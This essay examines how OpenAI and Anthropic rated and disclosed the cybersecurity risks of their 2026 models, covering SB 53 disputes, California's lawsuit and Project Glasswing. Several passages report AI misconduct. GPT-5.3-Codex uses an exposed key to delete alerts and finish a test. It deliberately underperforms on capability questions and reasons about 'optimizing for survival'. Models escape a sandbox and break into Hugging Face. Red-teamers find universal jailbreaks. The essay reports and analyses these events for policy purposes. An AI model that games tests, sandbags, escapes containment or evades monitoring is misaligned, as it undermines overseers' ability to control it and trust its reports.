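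A model that might help someone build a biological weapon does not meet the first condition. Anthropic could therefore redact the crucial evidence about that danger without having to show it to an outside reviewer. This exception is strange because the public most needs outside review in biology, where secrecy is easiest to justify.

The Trust can close the gap by requesting a review of all or part of any risk report, but it can keep the review private. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's August report, notes that the Trust had not requested a review and urges it to do so next time. GovAI considered the new risk reports valuable for transparency but observed that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

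## GPT-5.3-Codex and the disputes over OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings, 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs software over long tasks, on 5 February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as the first launch that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The company had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the High threshold, but could not rule it out.

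OpenAI had used almost the same words about biology seven months earlier, but this time the label had legal consequences. SB 53, a California law in force since January, requires large AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Within a week, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating the law.

### Three tests and a rule

Under OpenAI's framework, a model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks. It could do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automatically finding and exploiting security flaws that matter in practice.

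OpenAI looked at past attacks that had caused severe harm in either way. It concluded that every one had required skill at finding advanced exploits, running an attack from start to finish, and doing so consistently. It then matched a test to each skill.

| Test | Task | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | Break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text | No real change | Baseline |
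| CVE-Bench | Find and exploit real flaws in web applications without seeing their source code | 90% | 87% |
| Cyber Range | Complete a multi-step attack on a simulated network | 12 of 15 scenarios | 8 of 15 scenarios |

OpenAI would consider a model High only if it reached a threshold on all three tests, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to do so. But OpenAI did not regard passing all three as proof that a model was High. Its simulated networks had no defenders who might notice an intruder and were less cluttered than real ones, and CVE-Bench covers only web applications. Even a perfect score would therefore have led OpenAI to say "we cannot rule it out".

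This was clearer than the biology section of the ChatGPT Agent card, which had no rule for combining the tests. However, the text of the new card does not give the three threshold scores, and at least one result may have been close to its threshold. OpenAI said GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on consistency, the skill it matched to CVE-Bench. OpenAI ran 34 of the benchmark's challenges three times each, or 102 attempts, so the gap between 87% and 90% is about three attempts and could easily be due to chance.

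The improvement on Cyber Range is more convincing, although a model passed a scenario if it succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. A model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt would pass 56% of the time, so a pass does not show that a model is reliable.

GPT-5.3-Codex also exploited mistakes in OpenAI's test environment. In one scenario, it set off so many alerts that the system stopped it from finishing. It then found an accidentally exposed key, used it to delete the alerts, and completed the task. After OpenAI fixed the mistake, the model kept trying similar things without success.

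The outside evidence was mixed. Irregular, a security company, found that GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded on 86% of its simulated network attacks, compared with 68% for GPT-5.2-Codex. It did slightly worse at finding and exploiting flaws (72% compared with 75%) and about the same at evading detection. GPT-5.2 Thinking, which OpenAI had not rated High, equalled or beat GPT-5.3-Codex in all three areas, though Irregular ran the models with different software. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of longer attacks under realistic constraints.

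The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used the model to find new bugs in real software. It saw the model still making progress after tens of hours of analysis. This is probably the best published evidence that the model might have been High, because finding real flaws is close to what the definition describes. But OpenAI did not publish how many bugs CAISI found or how serious they were. It was fair to say that High could not be ruled out, but not to say confidently that the model was High.

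Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was less careful in a post on X, where he called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" without mentioning the doubt (Fortune, 2026). Cybersecurity skill is also easier to advertise than biology skill, since a model that is good at breaking software is probably good at writing it, and OpenAI was trying to win back customers for its coding tools. Still, the system card reports a zero on CyScenarioBench, which someone writing an advertisement would have left out.

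### What the rating meant for users

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex despite the rating. Logged-in users got its advanced hacking abilities by default, subject to monitoring. Those who often used it for riskier work, such as searching for exploitable flaws, had to verify their identity through a new programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI could also send risky requests to a weaker model and warn, restrict or ban accounts.

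As with ChatGPT Agent, one automated system picked out relevant conversations and a second judged them. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the second system caught 89% of the responses it should have flagged, but only 24% of the responses it flagged should have been. Defenders test their own systems with much the same techniques that attackers use, so it is hard to tell from a single exchange which of the two is asking. The false alarms affected people OpenAI wanted as customers, which makes the rating a somewhat costly signal.

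The safeguards were also fairly unreliable. Red-teamers spent 1,375 hours attacking the second system and found six universal jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. It worked on 78% of the forbidden requests OpenAI supplied, with up to 200 tries at each. OpenAI released the model anyway, arguing that jailbreaks were hard to find, that it could still detect and punish people who used them, and that it would fix the ones it learned about. It withheld the full internal report on the safeguards because some details could help attackers.

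### The Midas Project's complaint

All of these measures were meant to stop people from misusing the model. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, complained about a different kind of safeguard. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported its argument, which runs as follows:

1. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity.
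2. For such a model, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment. These are protections in case the model itself deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do.
3. SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow its framework.
4. OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before deploying the model.
5. OpenAI therefore broke the law.

OpenAI rejected the second step. It had already written in a system card note that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. It had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests, that internal experts had confirmed this, and that the company was confident it had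 complied with SB 53.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because the model's weaker predecessor already had the world's best scores on benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The group argued that OpenAI should in any case have clarified the rule before the release.

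### Who read the framework correctly?

The critics have the better reading. OpenAI's framework lists the risk and the safeguards for each threshold in separate columns of a table. For High cybersecurity, the safeguards column calls for protections against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" and does not mention autonomy. The words "in conjunction with" appear only in the risk column, where OpenAI warns that an autonomous model that could get around its sandboxes (isolated environments for running software) or its monitoring could undermine the company's control of every other risk.

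OpenAI can reasonably reply that the safeguards exist to address that risk, so they serve no purpose if the model isn't autonomous. But another part of the framework lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the claims a developer can make to show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm. The obvious way to comply was to make this claim in a report on misalignment safeguards and support it with evidence. OpenAI instead treated the claim as a reason it did not need the safeguards.

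Such a report might have been hard to write. OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex for five months, but it reviewed the model's actions only afterward. The company admitted that this would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. It also had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

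OpenAI could not show that GPT-5.3-Codex was below the High threshold, so as a precaution it assumed that the model might be above it. It also could not measure long-range autonomy well, but it assumed that the model lacked it. The framework permits this difference because autonomy is only a "research category" with no formal threshold. The difference is still odd, especially since CAISI had just watched the model work productively for tens of hours.

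There was little sign that GPT-5.3-Codex would act against OpenAI. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found low overall rates of covert misbehaviour. But it found that the model sometimes deliberately did badly on questions about its abilities, and in some cases reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. OpenAI published these findings itself, along with the note that drew attention to the gap in its safeguards. It would probably have left out both if it had wanted to hide a violation.

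No official decision appears to have settled the dispute. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, and it does not seem to have announced a finding on the complaint since.

### What California requires developers to publish

SB 53 does not set a safety standard of its own. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law sets a low floor, requiring companies only to adopt a safety plan of their choice, communicate honestly about it, and follow it, changing it as needed.

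*California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the law firm Mayer Brown, summarises four main duties. Developers covered by the law must publish a safety framework, publish a report before making a new frontier model available, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. Another law firm, ZwillGen, explains that the largest developers' report on each model must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, give the results, and state whether outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as this report.

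Under the law, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is far higher, at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A developer could therefore be required to give the state information about a danger that it does not track under its own framework.

Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the law, they must explain each redaction and keep the unredacted text for five years. A developer that published a report in February 2026 must therefore keep the full version until February 2031. The rule is useful because a prosecutor who becomes suspicious years later can still ask for the original.

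The law does not give any outsider routine access to the redacted text, so nobody checks the explanations unless the state has some other reason to ask. Since the law requires *summaries* of risk assessments, a developer might also avoid scrutiny more simply, by leaving out an awkward detail without marking a redaction and arguing that a summary never includes everything.

*California SB 53* (2025) also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with a framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. That exception might protect OpenAI if it sincerely misread its own framework, but it covers only statements, and breaking the framework is a separate violation. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can sue under this law, so The Midas Project could complain to the state and to the press but could not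 take OpenAI to court.

A developer can also change its framework. The law requires only that it publish any material change within 30 days, with a short reason. OpenAI could therefore have lawfully avoided the dispute with a one-sentence change to its rule on misalignment before it launched GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Other laws on disclosure and audit

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that the law will require developers with annual revenue over $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million. Faster reporting would help after a break-in, but it would not settle disputes over what a framework means.

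Illinois goes further with a law signed in July 2026, which *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes as the first by a US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. An auditor with access to internal records could have asked in February whether OpenAI had the safeguards its framework described, but the audits do not begin until 2028.

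The European Union relies more on confidential disclosure. Companies that sign the safety chapter of its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) send the European Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each of their most capable models, explaining why they consider the risks acceptable. The public may see only a summary. This lets a regulator read evidence that would be dangerous to publish. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine companies under the EU's AI Act. But outsiders who doubt a company's rating have to trust the regulator to read the report carefully, and they learn very little even if it does.

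### The threshold OpenAI did not declare

Critics accused OpenAI in February of ignoring the consequences of a cybersecurity rating it had announced, and in July of failing to announce one.

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has passed its own red lines* (Nolan, 2026) identified them as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and a stronger, unreleased model. The models had found and used at least one "zero-day", a security flaw that the software's makers did not know about. Nolan reported that they were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. METR later investigated and thought they were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

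OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High. Calvin, Johnston and others argued that at least the unreleased model looked Critical. The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

A model meets the definition of Critical if, with suitable tools but no human intervention, it can find zero-days "of all severity levels" and build working attacks on them. It must be able to do this in many critical systems that are in real use and "hardened", meaning well defended. A model also meets the definition if it needs only a high-level goal to work out a novel strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it through from start to finish.

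| Part of the definition | Public facts about the July attack |
|---|---|
| No human intervention | The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI said it learned of it from Hugging Face |
| Zero-days "of all severity levels" | At least one zero-day, but no public evidence of every level |
| "Many" hardened critical systems | The models got through the defences of OpenAI and Hugging Face, which is hardly "many" |
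| A novel strategy from start to finish | The models got out of an isolated environment and into another company's servers |
| Only a high-level goal | OpenAI had given the models a test and had not told them to attack Hugging Face |

The facts do not clearly meet the first version of the definition. Johnston thought a plain reading favoured the Critical rating, but he acknowledged that the phrase "all severity levels" left room for dispute. The phrase might require a more serious flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's kernel, the core of its operating system.

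The second version fits better. The framework gives attacks involving new zero-days as an example of novel operations, and the models chose Hugging Face as a target without anyone suggesting it. It is doubtful whether "hardened" applies. If OpenAI's test environment was badly secured, escaping from it is weaker evidence of the models' skill.

This defence would be awkward for OpenAI, which would have to argue that its model was less dangerous than it looked because its own security was poor. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, also alleges poor security, describing the test environment as "flawed and exploitable". If the state is right, OpenAI looks more negligent, but the case for a Critical rating in July becomes somewhat weaker.

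The definition also does not specify whether a single copy of a model must have the ability or whether many copies working together would count. California alleges that hundreds of agents coordinated the attack. A group that size might succeed where a single agent would fail, and it would be strange to ignore what the group could do, because anyone who can run one copy of a model can usually run many.

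On the public facts, OpenAI should at least have said that it could not rule out Critical. Five months earlier, it had applied the same "cannot rule out" standard to GPT-5.3-Codex based on three imperfect benchmarks, each of which is weaker evidence than an attack on a real company.

### OpenAI's answer and its later ratings

OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models were Critical. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review involving outside advisers and the board's safety committee. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said that if the incident did not meet the threshold, OpenAI needed to explain much more about how the threshold worked.

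In August, after the July attack, OpenAI still rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High and announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in another model, Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that further tests had led it to believe Astra met the Critical threshold. It called Astra the first model to receive that designation, so it had not given the Critical label to either of the models it blamed for the attack.

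The GPT-6 Astra system card followed two days later. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that, in expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a web browser and in an operating system's kernel, and built working exploits for them. The kernel flaw is the kind of evidence that Johnston thought might have been missing in July. OpenAI may have set its threshold there, which would make its ratings consistent, but it could easily have said so when people asked.

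Astra's case also shows that a company can move from "we cannot rule it out" to "yes" within weeks. Anthropic never settled the question for Claude Opus 4, nor did OpenAI for ChatGPT Agent. The question is easier to settle in cybersecurity, because testing an exploit is much quicker than running a laboratory trial.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on the model's internal deployment and a long chapter on its alignment, including tests of whether it obeys restrictions and heeds warnings. The Midas Project had complained about closely related subjects in February. But InfoQ also noted that people's ability to monitor Astra by reading its chain of thought had declined substantially. That weakens one of the main protections against a misaligned model just as the model becomes more dangerous.

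By November, nine months after the first precautionary High rating, OpenAI was focusing on the higher threshold, Critical. The contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) list cybersecurity tests for Critical capability but none for High, presumably because the company no longer doubted that the model reached High. For biology, they still list tests for both.

### California goes to court

On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct he considers risky.

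The title page of the complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53, and the case does not depend on whether a model was Critical. Bonta's allegations that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards resemble the Midas Project's complaint, but the introduction concentrates on the attack and on poor oversight of tests.

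The lawsuit is also partly about withheld evidence. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to provide details of all the incidents it knew about. The state says its subpoenas produced only a little public information, some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. A coalition of state attorneys general has also demanded more transparency, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

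No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI developer had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the Attorney General's office.

If the state's account is accurate, it shows how limited public pressure can be. Journalists and the Midas Project could ask OpenAI for its evidence, but OpenAI had no obligation to reply, and even an attorney general with subpoenas says he struggled to get it.

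### Does the risk of enforcement discourage declarations?

The February declaration gave outsiders something to enforce because the framework attached a written consequence to the label and a law made the framework binding. It did not matter that the rating was precautionary. OpenAI never argued that its uncertainty about the model weakened its duties, and letting a developer escape a safeguard by adding "we cannot rule it out" to its announcement would set a bad precedent. The obstacle to the complaint was a condition that OpenAI said it had always intended and that nobody knew how to measure.

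In July, outsiders had much stronger evidence of danger but less they could enforce, because the framework leaves the rating to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and its leadership. A company that follows its own procedure and reaches a doubtful conclusion may not have violated anything. Outsiders can hold a developer to the consequences of declaring a model potentially dangerous, but forcing it to make that declaration is much harder.

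This gives a developer a reason to stay quiet about risks. A declaration creates duties that the developer may later be accused of breaking, and it can become evidence of what the developer knew. In its complaint, California accuses OpenAI of testing models "it knew to be dangerous" and points out that the company had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

There is little sign so far that this has happened. OpenAI faced a complaint within days of its first High rating in cybersecurity, yet it later rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High and Astra as Critical. Its experience is weak evidence, because silence would have looked terrible after the Hugging Face attack, and nobody can count the declarations that companies decided not to make. The fines are also too small to matter much. The maximum for one violation of SB 53 is about half of what Active Site spent on its laboratory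 trial with 153 novices. Pausing a training run or using a fifth more computing power for monitoring costs a leading developer far more, so the safeguards are probably a bigger deterrent than the law. A large judgment in the California lawsuit could change that.

Liability is more likely to affect how companies write their frameworks. In the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, OpenAI promised to make its narrower reading explicit in future versions of its framework, which SB 53 allows. Other developers can likewise promise less or use vaguer terms. They could still announce that a model is dangerous, but the announcement would commit them to very little.

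The best remedy would be to make it as risky for a developer to stay silent without justification about whether a model meets a threshold as to break a promise. Illinois's audits might help if the auditors examine whether a developer should have declared that a model met a threshold, as well as whether it kept its promises after declaring so. Regulators could also require a developer to explain publicly, within a fixed time after a serious incident, why the model involved does or does not meet each threshold. OpenAI could have published such an explanation in July without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

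## Claude Mythos Preview and the charge of advertising, April 2026

On 7 April 2026, two months after OpenAI first rated a model High in cybersecurity, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not sell to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Criminals could use the same skill to break into that software.

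Anthropic instead gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Under the programme, called Project Glasswing, they could use it only for cybersecurity. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Many people took the announcement as a warning and many others as unusually good advertising.

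### What Anthropic disclosed

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described how Anthropic searched for software flaws. Staff put a program and its source code in an isolated environment and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. Many copies of the model worked in parallel on different files, and a final copy judged whether each reported flaw was real and important. More than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, so Anthropic withheld the details of those and described only a few examples.

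| Software | What Mythos Preview found or built | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, an operating system known for security | A 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash a machine remotely | Does not give control of the machine |
| FFmpeg, which processes video | A 16-year-old flaw in decoding a common format | Anthropic did not consider it critical |
| FreeBSD, another operating system | A flaw and a working attack that gives a stranger full control over the network | Affects machines running a particular file-sharing service |
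| Linux kernel | A chain of flaws that turns an ordinary user into an administrator | The attacker needs access to the machine first |
| A web browser | An attack combining four flaws to escape the browser's protections | Anthropic did not name the browser |
| A virtual machine monitor, which separates customers' systems in the cloud | A flaw that lets one customer's system corrupt the host's memory | Unnamed and unpatched, and the model could not build a working attack |

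The OpenBSD flaw illustrates the reasoning involved. When one computer sends data to another, the receiver can report which stretches have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. A new report can close a gap or add one at the end of the list. Mythos Preview found that OpenBSD did not check where a reported stretch began. An attacker could pick a starting number so far out of range that the arithmetic overflowed, and OpenBSD would treat the number as both below the gap and above everything received so far. It would then delete the only gap on the list, try to attach a new one to the deleted entry, and crash. Anthropic ran its search on OpenBSD a thousand times for under $20,000 and got several dozen other findings.

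The most widely repeated figure came from a Firefox test in which Mythos Preview built working attacks on the browser's JavaScript engine 181 times, while Claude Opus 4.6 had managed two in several hundred attempts. Anthropic's system card explains that Mythos Preview made 250 attempts, starting from crashes Opus 4.6 had already found, and that the test left out Firefox's sandbox and other defences. Almost every success used the same two bugs, which Mozilla had since fixed, so the model had not found 181 ways into Firefox. When Anthropic removed those bugs from the test, the success rate fell from 72% to 4.4%. The model was still much better than its predecessor at turning a crash into an attack.

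### A decision outside the RSP

Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the system card that its decision to withhold Mythos Preview "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The policy had no threshold for hacking, and Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risk from the dangers it did cover remained low. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview fell short of the threshold for automated AI research, but it was less sure of this than for any earlier model.

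Anthropic considered the model low-risk under its Responsible Scaling Policy but too risky for general release. These judgments can be consistent, because the policy covers disasters on the scale of destabilising the world, and a wave of hospital hacks could be terrible without reaching that level. But Anthropic made the decision to withhold the model outside the policy and set no rule for when the restriction would end. It said it first needed better safeguards against dangerous outputs, without specifying how good they had to be or how many flaws its partners had to fix. Outsiders therefore had no standard for judging whether a later release came too early.

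One part of the RSP arguably did apply. When Anthropic publicly deployed a model significantly more capable than those in its last risk report, it had to publish a discussion of how the model changed the risks. It published one on 7 April. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* points out that some launch partners had already been using the model for several weeks, and argues that this early access should have counted as public deployment. Anthropic could reply that a small research programme is not public. But then it is hard to see why adding 40 organisations would make it public, and the system card cites the rule as if it applied. The policy did not define public deployment, so the essay makes a better case that the rule was vague than that Anthropic broke it.

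### The GPT-2 precedent

OpenAI had made a similar announcement in February 2019 about GPT-2, a model that could continue a passage of text in fairly convincing English. It published a small version but withheld the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, because it feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation, spam and phishing. OpenAI called this an experiment in responsible disclosure and said it was not sure the decision was right.

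Other researchers ridiculed OpenAI's announcement about GPT-2. Some thought the company was seeking publicity, and some complained that they could not check its results without the model. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August 2019, and the full model in November, about nine months after the announcement. It then reported no strong evidence of misuse. It had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no sign that anyone had done so.

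OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 looks like a false alarm, and the model seems harmless by 2026 standards. But the lack of observed misuse is only moderate evidence that the caution was unnecessary. OpenAI could not see everything people did with the smaller versions, and for most of that period malicious users did not have the model it was worried about. The episode shows that a company can get enormous attention by withholding a model that turns out to cause little visible harm. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the GPT-2 paper, was running Anthropic when it announced Mythos Preview, so the company almost certainly knew this.

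OpenAI based its warning about GPT-2 on sample texts and a prediction about how people would behave, whereas Anthropic based its warning about Mythos Preview on flaws in real software that the developers could confirm and repair. The GPT-2 case is a good reason to distrust the phrase "too dangerous to release", but it isn't evidence about whether the OpenBSD flaw was real.

### How the announcement could work as advertising

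The advertising argument has three premises: the claim of danger raises the company's standing, outsiders cannot test the claim, and restricted access makes the product more desirable.

The claim plausibly raised Anthropic's standing. The company attributed the model's hacking ability to its general skill at coding and reasoning, and reported on the Glasswing page that the model had the highest scores of any on a range of coding tests. A company looking for a coding assistant would take the warning as a recommendation. *The AI Mythos* (Naureckas, 2026) quotes Brian Phillips of the Ringer, who complained that the AI industry has relied from the beginning on "wildly overwrought claims", many of them about how destructive its products could be.

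It is less clear whether outsiders could test the claim. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie, called the published examples a "highlight reel". They wanted to know how often the model reported flaws that did not exist, since skilled people would still have to sort through the results if it produced thousands of false alarms. They called for independent audits, mandatory disclosure of overall performance figures, and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers.

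Anthropic had published a partial answer. Its contractors reviewed 198 reports and agreed with the model's severity rating exactly in 89% of them and within one level in 98%. But the 198 were not a random sample, because Anthropic sent reviewers the flaws it considered most severe, after the model had filtered out weak reports. They therefore only weakly support Anthropic's estimate of over a thousand critical flaws and thousands more of high severity. For memory errors, which made up most of the published examples, an automatic tool can confirm that the program crashes, and Anthropic had not yet seen a false alarm in FFmpeg. The objection by Schneier and Lie therefore applies mainly to flaws that no such tool can confirm.

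Outsiders could also inspect the few flaws that developers had patched, and Anthropic published hash commitments for some of the others. This evidence showed that the model could find serious flaws, but not how often it did so or how much human help it needed.

The evidence that restricted access made the model more desirable is weaker. ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* called Glasswing "Anthropic's most concrete enterprise moat" (an advantage competitors would find hard to copy) and reported that it had grown to more than 200 institutional partners. The free credits also worked like a trial. Once they ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (short chunks of text) that the model read and $125 per million that it wrote. This suggests that Glasswing was good for business, but not that Anthropic would have sold less by releasing the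 model.

Even if all three premises are true, they show only that Anthropic benefited from the announcement. It would have benefited just as much if the model was exactly as dangerous as the company said. Gary Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, relayed a friend's view that outsiders cannot tell real concern from fear-mongering used for marketing. He nevertheless credited Anthropic with "admirable restraint" and concluded that governments should oversee such releases.

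### Newport's case for hype

In *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, the writer Cal Newport went further and argued that there was little evidence of a real change. He noted that language models had been exploiting known flaws since at least 2024, when GPT-4 exploited 87% of those it was given in one experiment. Anthropic had also said that Opus 4.6 found more than 500 previously unknown flaws, some decades old. On CyberGym, a benchmark in which models reproduce known flaws from a description, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%. Newport considered this solid but incremental progress.

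Newport was right that the ability to find flaws was not new, and that much of the press coverage suggested otherwise. But CyberGym, the benchmark he chose, is a poor measure of what had changed. It tests whether a model can trigger a flaw that somebody has already described, whereas Anthropic was mainly worried about models finding new flaws and building attacks from them. Even on CyberGym, the failure rate fell by about half, from 33.4% to 16.9%. In a separate Anthropic test on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, Opus 4.6 never took full control of a program, while Mythos Preview did so on ten fully patched targets. Anthropic ran this test itself, but it is more relevant to the claim than CyberGym.

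Newport concluded that people should almost entirely discount AI companies' claims until someone independent verifies them. That rule is sensible for choosing a product but works less well for security warnings, because a hospital that waits for verification may lose the time it needed to prepare. Software maintainers could sensibly check the flaws reported to them and ignore the promotional language.

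### What did restraint cost Anthropic?

Anthropic's defenders reply that companies do not usually advertise a product by refusing to sell it. If the model was as good as Anthropic said, withholding it meant giving up a lot of revenue. This would make the decision a costly signal, but only if Anthropic really lost that revenue and the publicity was not worth more.

Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, weakened this reply. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, he said the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available. Early testers' feedback then led Anthropic to launch it through a restricted programme. A company gives up more by cancelling a planned release than by never planning one, although Anthropic could presumably have planned one if it had thought the model safe.

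The cost also depended on whether Anthropic had enough computers to serve the model. Its revenue was running at about $30 billion a year, or roughly $5.2 billion over the nine weeks before it released a public version. If Anthropic had spare computers and a general release would have raised revenue by 10%, it gave up about $520 million in sales. If its computers were already busy, Mythos Preview would have had to replace older models on some of them. If it had taken over a tenth of the capacity and earned 20% more there than they did, Anthropic gave up about $100 million.

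These percentages are invented, and Anthropic's announcement cited security rather than capacity. The best evidence of a shortage is indirect and comes from June. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5* reported that most subscribers would lose included access to the public version after two weeks and have to use credits until Anthropic could restore it as a standard feature. This is consistent with a shortage of computing power, but it might also have been ordinary pricing. If there was a shortage in April, the argument from forgone sales is much weaker.

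Glasswing cost Anthropic less than the headline figure of $100 million, which was a maximum and consisted of credits rather than cash. The actual expense was the cost of running the model plus whatever Anthropic could otherwise have earned from those computers. Anthropic also donated $4 million in cash, a small amount for a company of its size.

These sums look even smaller beside the possible stock offering. By June, Anthropic had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion and confidentially filed draft papers for a listing. An announcement that raised this valuation by just 0.1% would have been worth $965 million, more than either estimate of lost sales. WNYC's *How Anthropic Sells Itself as an 'Ethical' AI Company* later reported that the offering was the largest ever, although the share price soon fell.

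None of this shows that Anthropic acted to please investors. A company preparing to go public also has reason to avoid exaggeration, because investors can sue if it misleads them, and a reputation for dangerous products attracts regulators. But Anthropic's restraint cannot prove good faith, because the company gave up little relative to what it might gain. Neither sceptics nor people who already trusted Anthropic had much reason to change their minds.

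### Withholding flaws that nobody has fixed

The better reply is that Anthropic followed ordinary practice. Security researchers who find a flaw usually tell the software's maker privately and give it time to fix the flaw before they publish. Anthropic set a limit of 90 days, with a possible extension of 45 days. Despite their complaints, Schneier and Lie called the announcement in many respects "exactly the kind of responsible disclosure that security researchers have long urged".

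This fully justifies withholding the technical details, since it would have been absurd to publish thousands of working attack instructions to prove that the warning was sincere. But it does not justify withholding totals, such as the share of reports that proved false or the hours staff spent checking them, because those figures would not help an attacker.

Ordinary disclosure practice also does not explain why the public could not use the model. Researchers often withhold the flaws they find, but they do not normally withhold the tools they used to find them. Fuzzers, programs that feed software large amounts of random input to make it crash, are freely available even though criminals can use them too. Anthropic acknowledged that fuzzers had ended up helping defenders and expected the same of AI in the long run. It restricted Mythos Preview on the grounds that attackers might gain more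 at first, since a model can write an attack in a night and a software maker may take months to distribute the repair. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on the model being much better than what attackers already had.

Anthropic also chose to announce the model after about a month of testing, when almost nothing had been repaired. It could have shown more evidence if it had waited, but it had some reasons to hurry. Graham expected other companies to have similar models within six to 18 months, and Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reported that a draft post about the model had already leaked through a misconfigured publishing system. After the leak, Anthropic could not have kept the model secret, though it could have said less about it.

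### Aisle's replication with smaller models

The security company Aisle soon challenged the idea that attackers needed a model like Mythos Preview. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort isolated the relevant code for flaws described in Anthropic's announcement and gave it to small, cheap models that anyone can use. All eight models he tried found the FreeBSD flaw. The smallest used 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens.

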